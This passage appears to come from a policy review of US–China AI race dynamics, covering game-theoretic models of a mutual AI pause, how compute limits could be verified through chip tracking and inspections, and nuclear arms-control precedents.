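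Roussel and colleagues describe another way for restraint to fail. The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and has more to lose from an accident. The follower races because it sees its only chance to overtake. A shared fear of disaster is therefore not enough if only the leader can pause without giving up its chance of winning.

### What if the two sides disagree about the risk?

Suppose Washington puts the risk at 2% and Beijing puts it at 10%. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer mutual restraint, but it can predict that Washington will race, so it races too. An agreement could still hold if Washington expected Beijing to detect cheating quickly and respond, because Washington also prefers mutual restraint (a payoff of 6) to a mutual race (2.9). The agreement would then depend on verification, as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

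Expert opinion will not settle the matter soon. Roussel and colleagues cite survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and add that median estimates for human extinction are often about 5%. Both probabilities are above the 3.6% threshold, but that threshold comes from invented payoffs, and researchers do not decide national policy. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warned that expert disagreement could grow as AI systems spread and would make collective action harder.

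Governments negotiating about nuclear weapons had seen what the weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* makes the big assumption that the signatories of an AI treaty would take the danger about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether such a system would do what its makers intend. Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control of AI is growing, but much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls.

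Warnings from a rival are also easy to distrust. China is behind and would gain from an American pause, so Washington might treat Chinese alarm as a tactic, much as Sakharov thought Soviet leaders would have treated American restraint over the hydrogen bomb. With several developers, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse".

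### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman address people who want the United States to race because superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They accept that premise, along with the premise that governments are rational and well informed, and argue that racing is then a terrible idea for three reasons:

- **War.** If the advantage would be decisive, China has reason to attack the American project before it is finished. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win. But a China that did not understand would not be racing, and huge data centres are hard to hide. If China thought it could win, the race would be so close that neither country could spare time for safety.
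- **Loss of control.** An advantage is decisive only if AI improves too quickly for anyone to catch up, which is also when people would find it hardest to keep control. A system that could defeat every army would be a threat to its own country too.
- **Concentrated power.** Whoever commanded the system would have the same advantage over the rest of the country. An American victory could therefore end American democracy, which is what many supporters of the race want to protect.

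This is a good reply to that argument, but it applies less to a government that wants better AI for ordinary commercial reasons and isn't thinking about a decisive advantage. Such a government could drift towards superintelligence without deciding to race. The danger of concentrated power also may not deter leaders who expect to hold that power.

Rendall and colleagues also name three risks of racing, but they do not assume that superintelligence would be decisive. A country that races may be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of AI. They think a deliberate attack is less likely than Katzke and Futerman do, because they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless data centres. They worry more about accidents and misjudgements. A race could push governments to automate nuclear decisions, and because AI is hard to measure, both sides might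 enter a crisis over Taiwan expecting to win.

One proposal, that rivals share what they learn about AI safety, needs very little trust. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen or misused Soviet bomb would have been dangerous for Americans too. No country would want its rival to lose control of a superintelligence either, so each has a reason to share these findings. A leader might still hesitate, since some safety methods also make AI more useful.

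### The case against slowing down

Fearon doubts that AI could undo nuclear deterrence, so he sees little reason for a costly race. He points out that nuclear weapons keep North Korea fairly safe from invasion despite its tiny economy. Even a perfect missile defence would not disarm a nuclear state, which could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. If he is right, W is smaller than the racers think, and even a low risk of disaster should be enough to stop them. But governments would have less reason to accept an intrusive treaty, because their nuclear deterrent would protect them if a rival got ahead. Fearon says he has no considered view on the most important risk, loss of control.

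Kreps thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. She compares the present with 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers knew little about each other's capabilities and stumbled into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She hopes advanced AI could simulate a crisis for both governments and show each how the other would probably interpret its next move. Her case depends on rivals publishing test results and revealing how much compute they use, and she admits that a country could gain by staying secret while its rival opened up.

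The evidence from companies also counts against Kreps's view. Brundage notes that by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Kreps also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which now looks much too long.

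In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing. He feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could last indefinitely, and he wanted the United States to stay well ahead. As Rendall and colleagues explain, he thought a large lead would let it use some of that time for safety work when the danger was greatest, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The plan has an advantage over a unilateral pause, which would use up the American lead without obliging China to do anything.

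Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed China would not attack first, and that an American government with a monopoly would still care about safety. A lead of a few months would also leave little time to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years, and stolen software could shorten that lead.

The Washington conference of 1921 is the best precedent for his plan. Britain and Japan accepted most of the American terms, but Hughes was offering to scrap ships that the United States had not yet finished. Baruch, who wanted to keep the American bombs until controls were working, failed in 1946. To repeat the success of 1921, the United States would have to offer to stop while it was still only slightly ahead, and its companies and generals would probably urge it to keep going.

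## Can limits on AI development be checked without exposing secrets?

If the United States offered to stop AI development while it was still slightly ahead, it would want proof that China had stopped too. Some of that proof would have to come from inside Chinese data centres, and China would want the same access to American ones. Those buildings hold the software that each country most wants to keep from the other.

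### When inspection makes an agreement impossible

Coe and Vaynman argue that because arms races are expensive, two rivals should usually be able to agree to keep the same balance of power while spending less. The common explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. But a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, so something must make states unwilling to allow it.

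In their model, one state may arm in secret, while the other watches and can respond by building its own weapons or attacking. The first state can admit inspectors or stay closed, which leaves the watcher to rely on its own intelligence. An agreement must be transparent enough that cheating is not worth the risk of detection, and secure enough that the watcher would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it learns.

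An example with invented numbers shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a state gains 6 by cheating unnoticed and loses 4 if the other side finds out. Cheating has no expected benefit once the chance of detection reaches 60%, because 0.4 × 6 = 0.6 × 4. Spies and satellites alone provide a 30% chance, so inspectors must provide the rest. Suppose also that each 10 percentage points they add exposes secrets worth 1 to the inspecting state if it turns on its partner, and that keeping the agreement is worth 4 to it. The inspecting state will keep the agreement as long as the chance of detection is no higher than 70%, so any chance from 60% to 70% meets both requirements. But if each 10 points exposes secrets worth 2, that limit falls to 50%, and no level of inspection meets both.

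Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed no secrets, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. How hard an agreement is to reach therefore depends on what else inspectors would see. Plants that produce nuclear material are large, few and fairly isolated, but turning that material into a bomb is quick, small-scale work that could happen at many military bases. To check a ban on that step, inspectors would have to visit places full of other secrets.

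### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though it hoped to restart them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing UN inspectors. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping Saddam Hussein's opponents plot against him. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and his palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work. Inspecting the office or the palaces could have shown the plotters how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

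Coe and Vaynman think Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections, and avoided the war, if the inspections had not endangered the regime. This claim may be too strong, since Iraq wanted to keep the option of rearming and Washington was already trying to remove Saddam. But recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials worrying about what inspectors might learn.

Between the world wars, Britain worried about what arms inspectors would reveal to an ally as well as to its rivals. It had promised in the Locarno treaty to defend France against a German attack. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that inspectors would show France how little Britain could do to keep its promise.

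In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors looking for intermediate-range missiles should be able to go anywhere at any time. It decided it could not accept this rule after realising that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American factories. American negotiators later suggested inspecting a single missile factory, using a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Both governments knew these inspections might miss some violations, but they accepted them in the 1987 treaty.

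Coe and Vaynman find that most arms agreements between the superpowers covered weapons each side could monitor from outside, without inspectors. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union dropped inspection to get the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Their theory explains less about why the two countries didn't agree to forgo the hydrogen bomb, since a test ban would have needed no inspectors.

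They suggest that a neutral inspectorate, better sensors and more open societies could ease the trade-off. China is too secretive for the last of these to help much, and Iraq's experience shows how a rival can compromise a neutral inspectorate.

### Where AI falls

The trade-off is harsher for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rate 24 kinds of weapons technology on two scales. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian versions, which determines how closely inspectors need to look. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines what else inspectors would see.

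| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements with few or no inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Nuclear inspectors have to enter facilities because a civilian programme looks much like the early stages of a military one, but they see few other military secrets there. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the country's reactors, but did not mention any wider military risk.

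Arms control for satellites became harder as the technology improved. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one, and armies and businesses increasingly depended on satellites. During the talks on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the table's least favourable cell, and it did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme.

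Vaynman and Volpe call this corner the "dead zone" and place AI in it, since an inspector might have to read a system's code to learn whether it was military. They suggest that governments limit how states use AI instead of what AI they possess, because outsiders can observe the effects of its use. They acknowledge that the response then comes after the damage. A late response may be tolerable for a drone attack, but it would be little use against a system that gave its owner a decisive advantage or escaped its makers' control.

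Katzke and Futerman argue that a treaty limited to superintelligence would be more practical because satellites can detect very large data centres. But a banned training run and a permitted one can take place in the same building, which also contains a company's most valuable secrets. A rule about how many chips a country has should therefore be much easier to check than one about how it uses them.

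### Tracking the chips

| What to check | Is a method ready? | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Largely, if producers cooperate | Output and customers |
| Existing chips | Inspections are; remote checks need more work | Sites and sizes of data centres |
| Large data centres | Yes, by satellite | Little that rivals cannot already see |
| What a cluster is running | Not against a determined government | Models and methods, unless the check conceals them |
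| What staff know | Yes | Possibly far more than compliance |

New chips are the easiest to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the specialised memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a registered data centre. China would also have to admit inspectors to its own chip factories.

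Nobody kept such a register for the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Even a tenth of that million would make a very large hidden cluster.

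An inspector can check that a registered chip is where its owner says by visiting and reading its serial number. American officials already do this for exported chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates such visits as highly effective but costly and invasive. Visits can also fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, a scheme that allegedly involved showing inspectors dummy servers.

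A remote check of a chip's location would reveal less. The chip answers a signal from trusted computers at known locations, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Avellar and Grunewald think exporters could use this within about a year. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), doubted that existing chips could withstand tampering by a government that possessed them, and thought more secure ones would take at least two years. The estimates differ partly because Avellar and Grunewald are mainly concerned with smugglers, whereas checks under a treaty would have to withstand tampering by governments.

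### Finding data centres

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest detectable size at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings. Electricity records can help, but they require the local power company's cooperation, and some factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power day and night.

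Searching for hidden AI facilities, like counting missile silos from orbit, gives away few secrets but cannot show what is happening inside. Developers may also be able to evade the search by spreading training over several smaller sites, so Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips and use the search as a backup.

### Checking what a cluster is running

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could check what a developer's chips had been used for. The developer would declare, in confidence, each large job the chips had done, including the model, data and code. Inspectors would rerun small parts of these jobs on a separate cluster that both governments had secured, and see whether the results matched. Power meters and other sensors would estimate how much work the chips had done in total. If the declared jobs accounted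 for nearly all of it, the chips would have had too little capacity left for a large secret training run.

A developer would want to show that it is following the limits without handing over its model. One option is Confidential Computing, a security feature of some AI chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing that data to each other. An inspector might learn only whether a model passed a test. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot project with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

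Another option is to fit a device to the cables between chips and compare the traffic with what the developer declared. This could work with existing chips, but both governments would have to trust the device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record what enters and leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides trust.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work by itself. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices on the network, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. A violator would have to evade all six. But they expect that a violator could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, so most of this redundancy is still theoretical.

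Cruder methods might be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the connections between small groups of chips. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to examine the equipment but not the code. Slower connections would be less useful if dangerous progress came from work done after the main training run. Scher and Thiergart think future agreements may have to cover that work.

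Inspectors could also confirm that the chips were switched off, which Koopmanschap and Barten propose for chips whose use nobody can verify. This would protect secrets very well, because no code would be running for inspectors to see. But everyone would lose the chips' useful work. Much of the difficulty of AI verification comes from wanting to stop one use of a cluster while allowing the others.

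### Asking the staff

A large AI project needs many people, and any of them might report a violation. Governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, and let inspectors interview engineers, without inventing new methods. A defector exposed the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which satellites had failed to reveal. Much of what Iraq had hidden about its weapons programmes came to light in the 1990s because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

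Both discoveries depended on luck. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods work, since a government may need only a few staff and choose loyal ones. Interviews could also expose secrets, because an engineer who can describe a violation can probably describe the company's best methods too. Baker and colleagues propose keeping whistleblowers' reports private and narrow in scope.

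### What nuclear inspections suggest

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, an earlier paper by Mauricio Baker (2023), who led the six-layer report, found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of agreement: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian weapons, and test bans. Inspectors had found ways to check weapons without learning too many of their secrets. Under New START, for example, Russian and American inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles through soft covers that hid the warheads' design.

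Earlier nuclear inspections were much worse. The International Atomic Energy Agency at first concentrated on sites governments had declared, and it missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. After the Gulf War of 1991 revealed how close Iraq had come to a bomb, dozens of countries accepted wider inspections. Baker concludes that governments should build a modest system for AI early, with rules that let it grow quickly, and pay for research into checks that protect secrets. He thinks that with this preparation, the problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors overcame.

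This is a reasonable basis for hope, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Few governments are known to have tried to cheat the strongest verification systems, and any that succeeded might still be undetected. It also took more than 20 years and a near-disaster to start closing the gap that Iraq had exploited. AI proposals may have a similar gap. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight of them and found that they focused more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones.

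### What if better algorithms need fewer chips?

The same chip can do more as researchers find better ways to train AI, whereas uranium does not become more explosive over time. Critics of compute limits argue that the number of chips needed for a dangerous system will keep falling until counting them no longer prevents anything. As a hypothetical example, suppose the number needed falls to a third each year. A system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three, few enough that a satellite might miss the building that houses them.

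Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden clusters would fail before other checks. Inspectors could still monitor known chips individually, though this would cost more as smaller clusters came to matter, and they could track new chips as long as few factories could make them. Analysts can find most clusters of 10,000 or more H100 chips if nobody is deliberately hiding them, but a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection. These estimates rest on public research, and intelligence agencies may do better. However, a treaty that Aaron Scher and others drafted in 2025 would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, a threshold hundreds of times lower than 10,000.

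One reply is that hidden chips are mainly a problem at the start. If inspectors tracked every new chip, a government could not add to its secret stock, and the old chips would gradually wear out. This reduces the danger only if the stock shrinks faster than the algorithms improve. At the hypothetical rate of improvement above, a hidden cluster would have to lose two-thirds of its chips every year for the danger to stay the same.

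Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on compute will hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. This approach suits AI that helps hackers, because defenders can use the time to repair their software. It is less suited to superintelligence, since nobody knows whether any defence would be enough. An agreement might then provide only a few extra years, which could still be worthwhile if researchers used them to learn how to control such a system.

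Governments could also slow the improvement itself. Baker and colleagues mention limits on chip manufacturing and on algorithm experiments that need a lot of compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to enforce a ban on certain kinds of research. Violators would want to use monitored clusters because most of the compute is there, so inspectors could run software that searched every prompt and output of the AI systems on those clusters for signs of forbidden work. This would address the objection more directly than counting chips does. But the prompts and outputs would also include companies' plans and perhaps military ones, so neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept such a search unless it can be sure the other side learns only whether the software found a violation.

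## What would deter a secret advance during an AI pause?

Inspectors could not promise to catch every secret AI project, but even a modest chance of discovery may deter a government from cheating, as long as the other side would find out in time to respond.

### Why repetition is not enough

In Gan's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 3.2 (T) if it advances while its rival pauses, 2.5 (C) if both pause, 1.0 (R) if both advance and 0.6 (S) if it pauses while its rival advances. If the countries choose only once, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Mutual restraint can last if they choose again every year, because a country that cheats loses its rival's cooperation in later years. The simplest such arrangement is a "grim trigger", under which each side pauses until the other advances and then advances every year after that.

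Suppose a government values next year's payoff at a fraction δ of this year's. This fraction is its discount factor, and it is close to 1 for a patient government. Pausing for ever is worth C/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth T this year and R in every later year, which comes to T + δR/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With Gan's payoffs, the right-hand side is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32, so even a government that cared only a third as much about next year as about this one would keep to the agreement.

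This argument assumes that there is always a next year in which to punish the cheater. But a country that gained a decisive advantage in secret would have no punishment to fear. Let q be the probability that a secret advance becomes decisive before the other side catches it, and suppose the winner then receives T every year. If the other side does catch it, the cheater gets T for one year and R after that. Restraint now requires

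δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

An extremely patient government, with δ close to 1, would therefore comply only if q were at most (C − R)/(T − R) = 1.5/2.2, or about 68%. Above that limit, patience cannot help, because a patient government also values a permanent victory more. A government with a discount factor of 0.5 would comply only if q were below 36%. If a breakout were worth 10 instead of 3.2, the limit for even the most patient government would fall from 68% to 17%.

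*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, models two countries choosing between careful and accelerated development. In each round there is a fixed chance that one of them develops AGI, which ends the game. Until then, both earn returns from the weaker systems they build.

In the simplest version, each country picks one strategy and keeps to it. Suppose a country that accelerates against a careful rival gains 1 on average in the round when AGI arrives, after allowing for the extra danger. To keep both countries careful, careful development must earn about 0.11 more per round than accelerating if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 1 more if the chance is 50%. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer. Careful development may not earn more at all, since a faster developer might win the customers.

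Both countries in that model keep building AI throughout. During a pause neither should be building it, so the danger is that one side advances in secret. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that punishment works only if countries can detect cheating, but their model does not include the chance or cost of detection.

### How much monitoring would be enough?

Gan does include them, starting with how long a follower would need to overtake a leader that has stopped. The main example takes several inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project. The follower is six months behind and advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but fades as the gap closes because there is less left to learn. So if the leader stops, the follower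 needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

In the simplest case, the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. If diffusion is at first u times as fast as that research, catching up with a halted leader takes (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u times as long as the original lead. When u is 3.9, this factor is about 2, so a six-month lead takes about 12 months to close.

The response window, w, is those 12 months minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme. In the main example, restarting takes no time.

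The two countries then decide how much monitoring to pay for. Gan measures it by m, the rate at which monitoring would discover a secret advance. If m is 0.1 a month, for example, a discovery takes ten months on average. The chance that a secret advance escapes discovery for the whole window is e^(−mw). A cheater that escapes gets T. A cheater that doesn't gets R, because the other side restarts. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

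e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C,

which rearranges to

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w.

With these payoffs the logarithm is 0.383, so a window of 12 months requires m to be at least 0.032 a month. Monitoring at that rate is very weak, since it would take 31 months on average to discover a secret advance and would have only a 32% chance of discovering one within the window. It is enough to deter cheating because a government that is caught ends up 1.5 worse off than if it had complied, while one that succeeds ends up only 0.7 better off. The 68% chance that an advance goes undetected within the window is the same limit as in the repeated game, where a very patient government faces the same gamble between T and R.

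Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff, by an amount Gan sets at 27 × m. Neither country will accept a loss greater than its gain from the agreement, C − R = 1.5, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Together, the two limits require a window of at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

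Deterrence of this kind gives little protection if it fails. A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued victory more than its rival had guessed, would succeed about two times in three. Cutting that to one time in ten would require monitoring six times as intense, which would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Even with the most intense monitoring both countries would accept, a breakout on the first day would succeed about half the time, which few defence ministries would consider safe.

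### Why a pause weakens with time

During a pause, both countries' best models stay as they are, but their data centres keep growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the research it supports doubles every year. A country that starts cheating later therefore has more compute to close the same gap.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the agreement after paying for it |
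|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A mutual race is worth 1.0, so from month 18.9 both countries would rather race than continue the pause. Comparing only their best models would not reveal this change, because the gap between those models would be the same as on the first day.

A fixed standard for inspectors would have the same weakness. A rule that they must find any violation within a year would be strict enough on the first day of the pause, but a year later a cheater could overtake the leader in 8.6 months, before the deadline. Gan suggests tightening the deadline over time or ending the pause earlier. The problem is serious for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, whose pause would last five years.

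The date moves a good deal when Gan changes the assumptions.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

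If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.8 months, but they have only 12 even on the first day. The model stops applying after month 31.8 for a different reason. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, so after that point less time remains than the follower needs to catch up, and the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could overtake it.

Matched safety research makes mutual restraint safer, though it doesn't slow a cheater down. Gan estimates that it would cut the assumed 10% risk of catastrophe during cooperation to 6.8%. That raises C from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more valuable. Inspectors would have to check the safety research too, but the agreement would still last longer if this raised the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

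The growth of compute and the cost of monitoring affect the date most. An agreement that also limited new chips would directly slow the growth of compute, and in this model the window shrinks only as compute grows. Limiting chips would be expensive, since companies use the same chips to serve their customers.

### When the rivals are nearly level

The follower in the main example has far less research capacity of its own than the leader. If it had as much compute as the leader and learned nothing from the leader, but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and no agreement could start at the original price of monitoring. An agreement could start at half that price, because the window needed would fall to about 3.4 months.

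If the two countries were exactly level, any secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once. In Gan's analysis of this case, cooperation depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If a six-month lead is enough, the countries never reach an agreement. If it takes a 12-month lead, cooperation is worthwhile until month 12.4.

The dispute over how China keeps up with American AI therefore matters for a treaty. The United States would have a fairly long time to respond to a Chinese breakout if Chinese companies depend mainly on copying American models, as the House Homeland Security Committee believes, but much less if they depend mainly on their own research. American policy could lengthen that time in either case. In Gan's simulations, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip controls might, raises its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving diffusion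 through better security at the leader's laboratories raises it to 14.9 months.

But a follower that expects to gain little from an agreement has more reason to cheat. In the main example, each country gets half of the control over what follows, whether they cooperate or race. If the leader gets 55% instead, cooperation ends in month 10.8, and at 60% it ends in month 2.9. If the follower gets 55%, cooperation lasts until month 25.7. This suggests that Washington would benefit from offering Beijing something in return for accepting second place.

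### Would the other side really restart?

A threat to resume AI development deters a secret advance only if the country that was cheated would rather race than keep waiting. In the main example it would, because a mutual race is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. The comparison assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race.

Gan's timings come from a much more dangerous scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, while a 36-month mutual pause carries a 2.3% risk. With an 80% risk, half of the control over the future is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and racing is 0.6 worse than waiting. The leader would therefore stay paused even after discovering that the follower had cheated. The follower could work this out, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating.

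Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, so the threat to race becomes believable after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, the window is too short for that threat to deter a secret advance. Deterrence would therefore sustain an agreement at this level of risk for about four months, and only if both sides had already kept the agreement for the first six months without an effective deterrent.

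A lower risk does not solve the problem, because the countries would gain less by avoiding the race. If a race carried a 28% risk, the leader would be willing to restart it from the first day, but cooperation would last 0.1 months at the original price of monitoring and 5.3 months at half that price. The headline result of 18.9 months depends on the danger being large enough to make a pause valuable but small enough that a betrayed government would still race.

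Harsher punishments might help. Iklé wanted a cheater to end up worse off than if it had never signed, while a caught cheater in Gan's model only goes back to the race. If an extra penalty cut a caught cheater's payoff from 1.0 to 0.5, the window needed would fall from 6.9 months to 5.4, about the same improvement as from matched safety research. But it is difficult to find a penalty that the injured country would really impose.

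Some strategists suggest threatening to sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, argues that this threat is not credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Countries may also be tempted to sabotage each other when neither has cheated. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, yet each does better by sabotaging the other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, although shared dangers that build up over time could make cooperation possible.

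### What Gan's model leaves out

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values placed on survival and control. The catch-up times come from a model of how AI develops, but the date on which cooperation ends also depends on those values and on the assumed price of monitoring, so month 18.9 should not be read as a forecast. The finding that the window shrinks while compute grows is firmer, because it holds in every version that starts with a window.

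The price of monitoring covers only resources and leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn, which is a large omission. If exposing secrets added 75% to the price, the two countries could not agree even on the first day. The damage might also fall mostly on one country, which could then refuse to sign.

Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that both governments accept the findings. Real evidence would be less clear. The Soviet Union denied for six years that a radar visible from space broke a treaty, and a hidden training run would be easier to deny. A false alarm could also restart the race even if nobody had cheated.

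Another of the model's assumptions, that a secret programme runs at the follower's normal full speed, may make the problem look worse than it is. A programme that had to fit into a small hidden cluster would be slower, which would give the other side longer to respond.

Gan's model also counts a breakout as decisive once the follower overtakes the leader's frozen AI systems. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months. But the leader is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, because it has much more research capacity once it restarts. A breakout by such a follower would be decisive only if it could exploit its temporary lead, for example in a military crisis. A breakout by the leader might be more dangerous. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to one.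 If that window also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation ends in month 12.4.

Even with enough monitoring, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because neither country would gain by pausing alone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reasoned this way on 8 September 2026, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. If China's leaders believe the same about the United States, both countries will race even though each would prefer a verified pause. Gan shows that restraint could be stable once both sides expect it, but this result doesn't explain how they would come to expect it.

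### Can too much information be dangerous?

In Gan's model, the only drawback of monitoring is its cost. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that knowing more about a rival can raise the risk of disaster. Each state in their model divides its effort between safety and speed. A state's chance of winning depends on its performance lead and on the race's decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead matters. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 98% when it is 20.

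States that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less and can take more safety precautions, while states that learn they are close both neglect safety to get ahead. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. This qualifies Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding about the danger of information, because their model assumed a fully decisive race, in which the competitor with the best performance always wins.

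Learning about a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up, and the Cold War has an example of each. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only four, the United States had 40. Better information might have slowed that race. But when the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed how advanced the Soviet satellite programme was, the United States sped up its own and launched a satellite four months later.

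A race to superintelligence between countries a few months apart could well be close and decisive, and openness is most dangerous in that kind of race. This is a reason to design inspections that show whether a country is complying without showing how good its AI is. It is not a reason to abandon inspections, because Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model a pause that somebody could secretly break.

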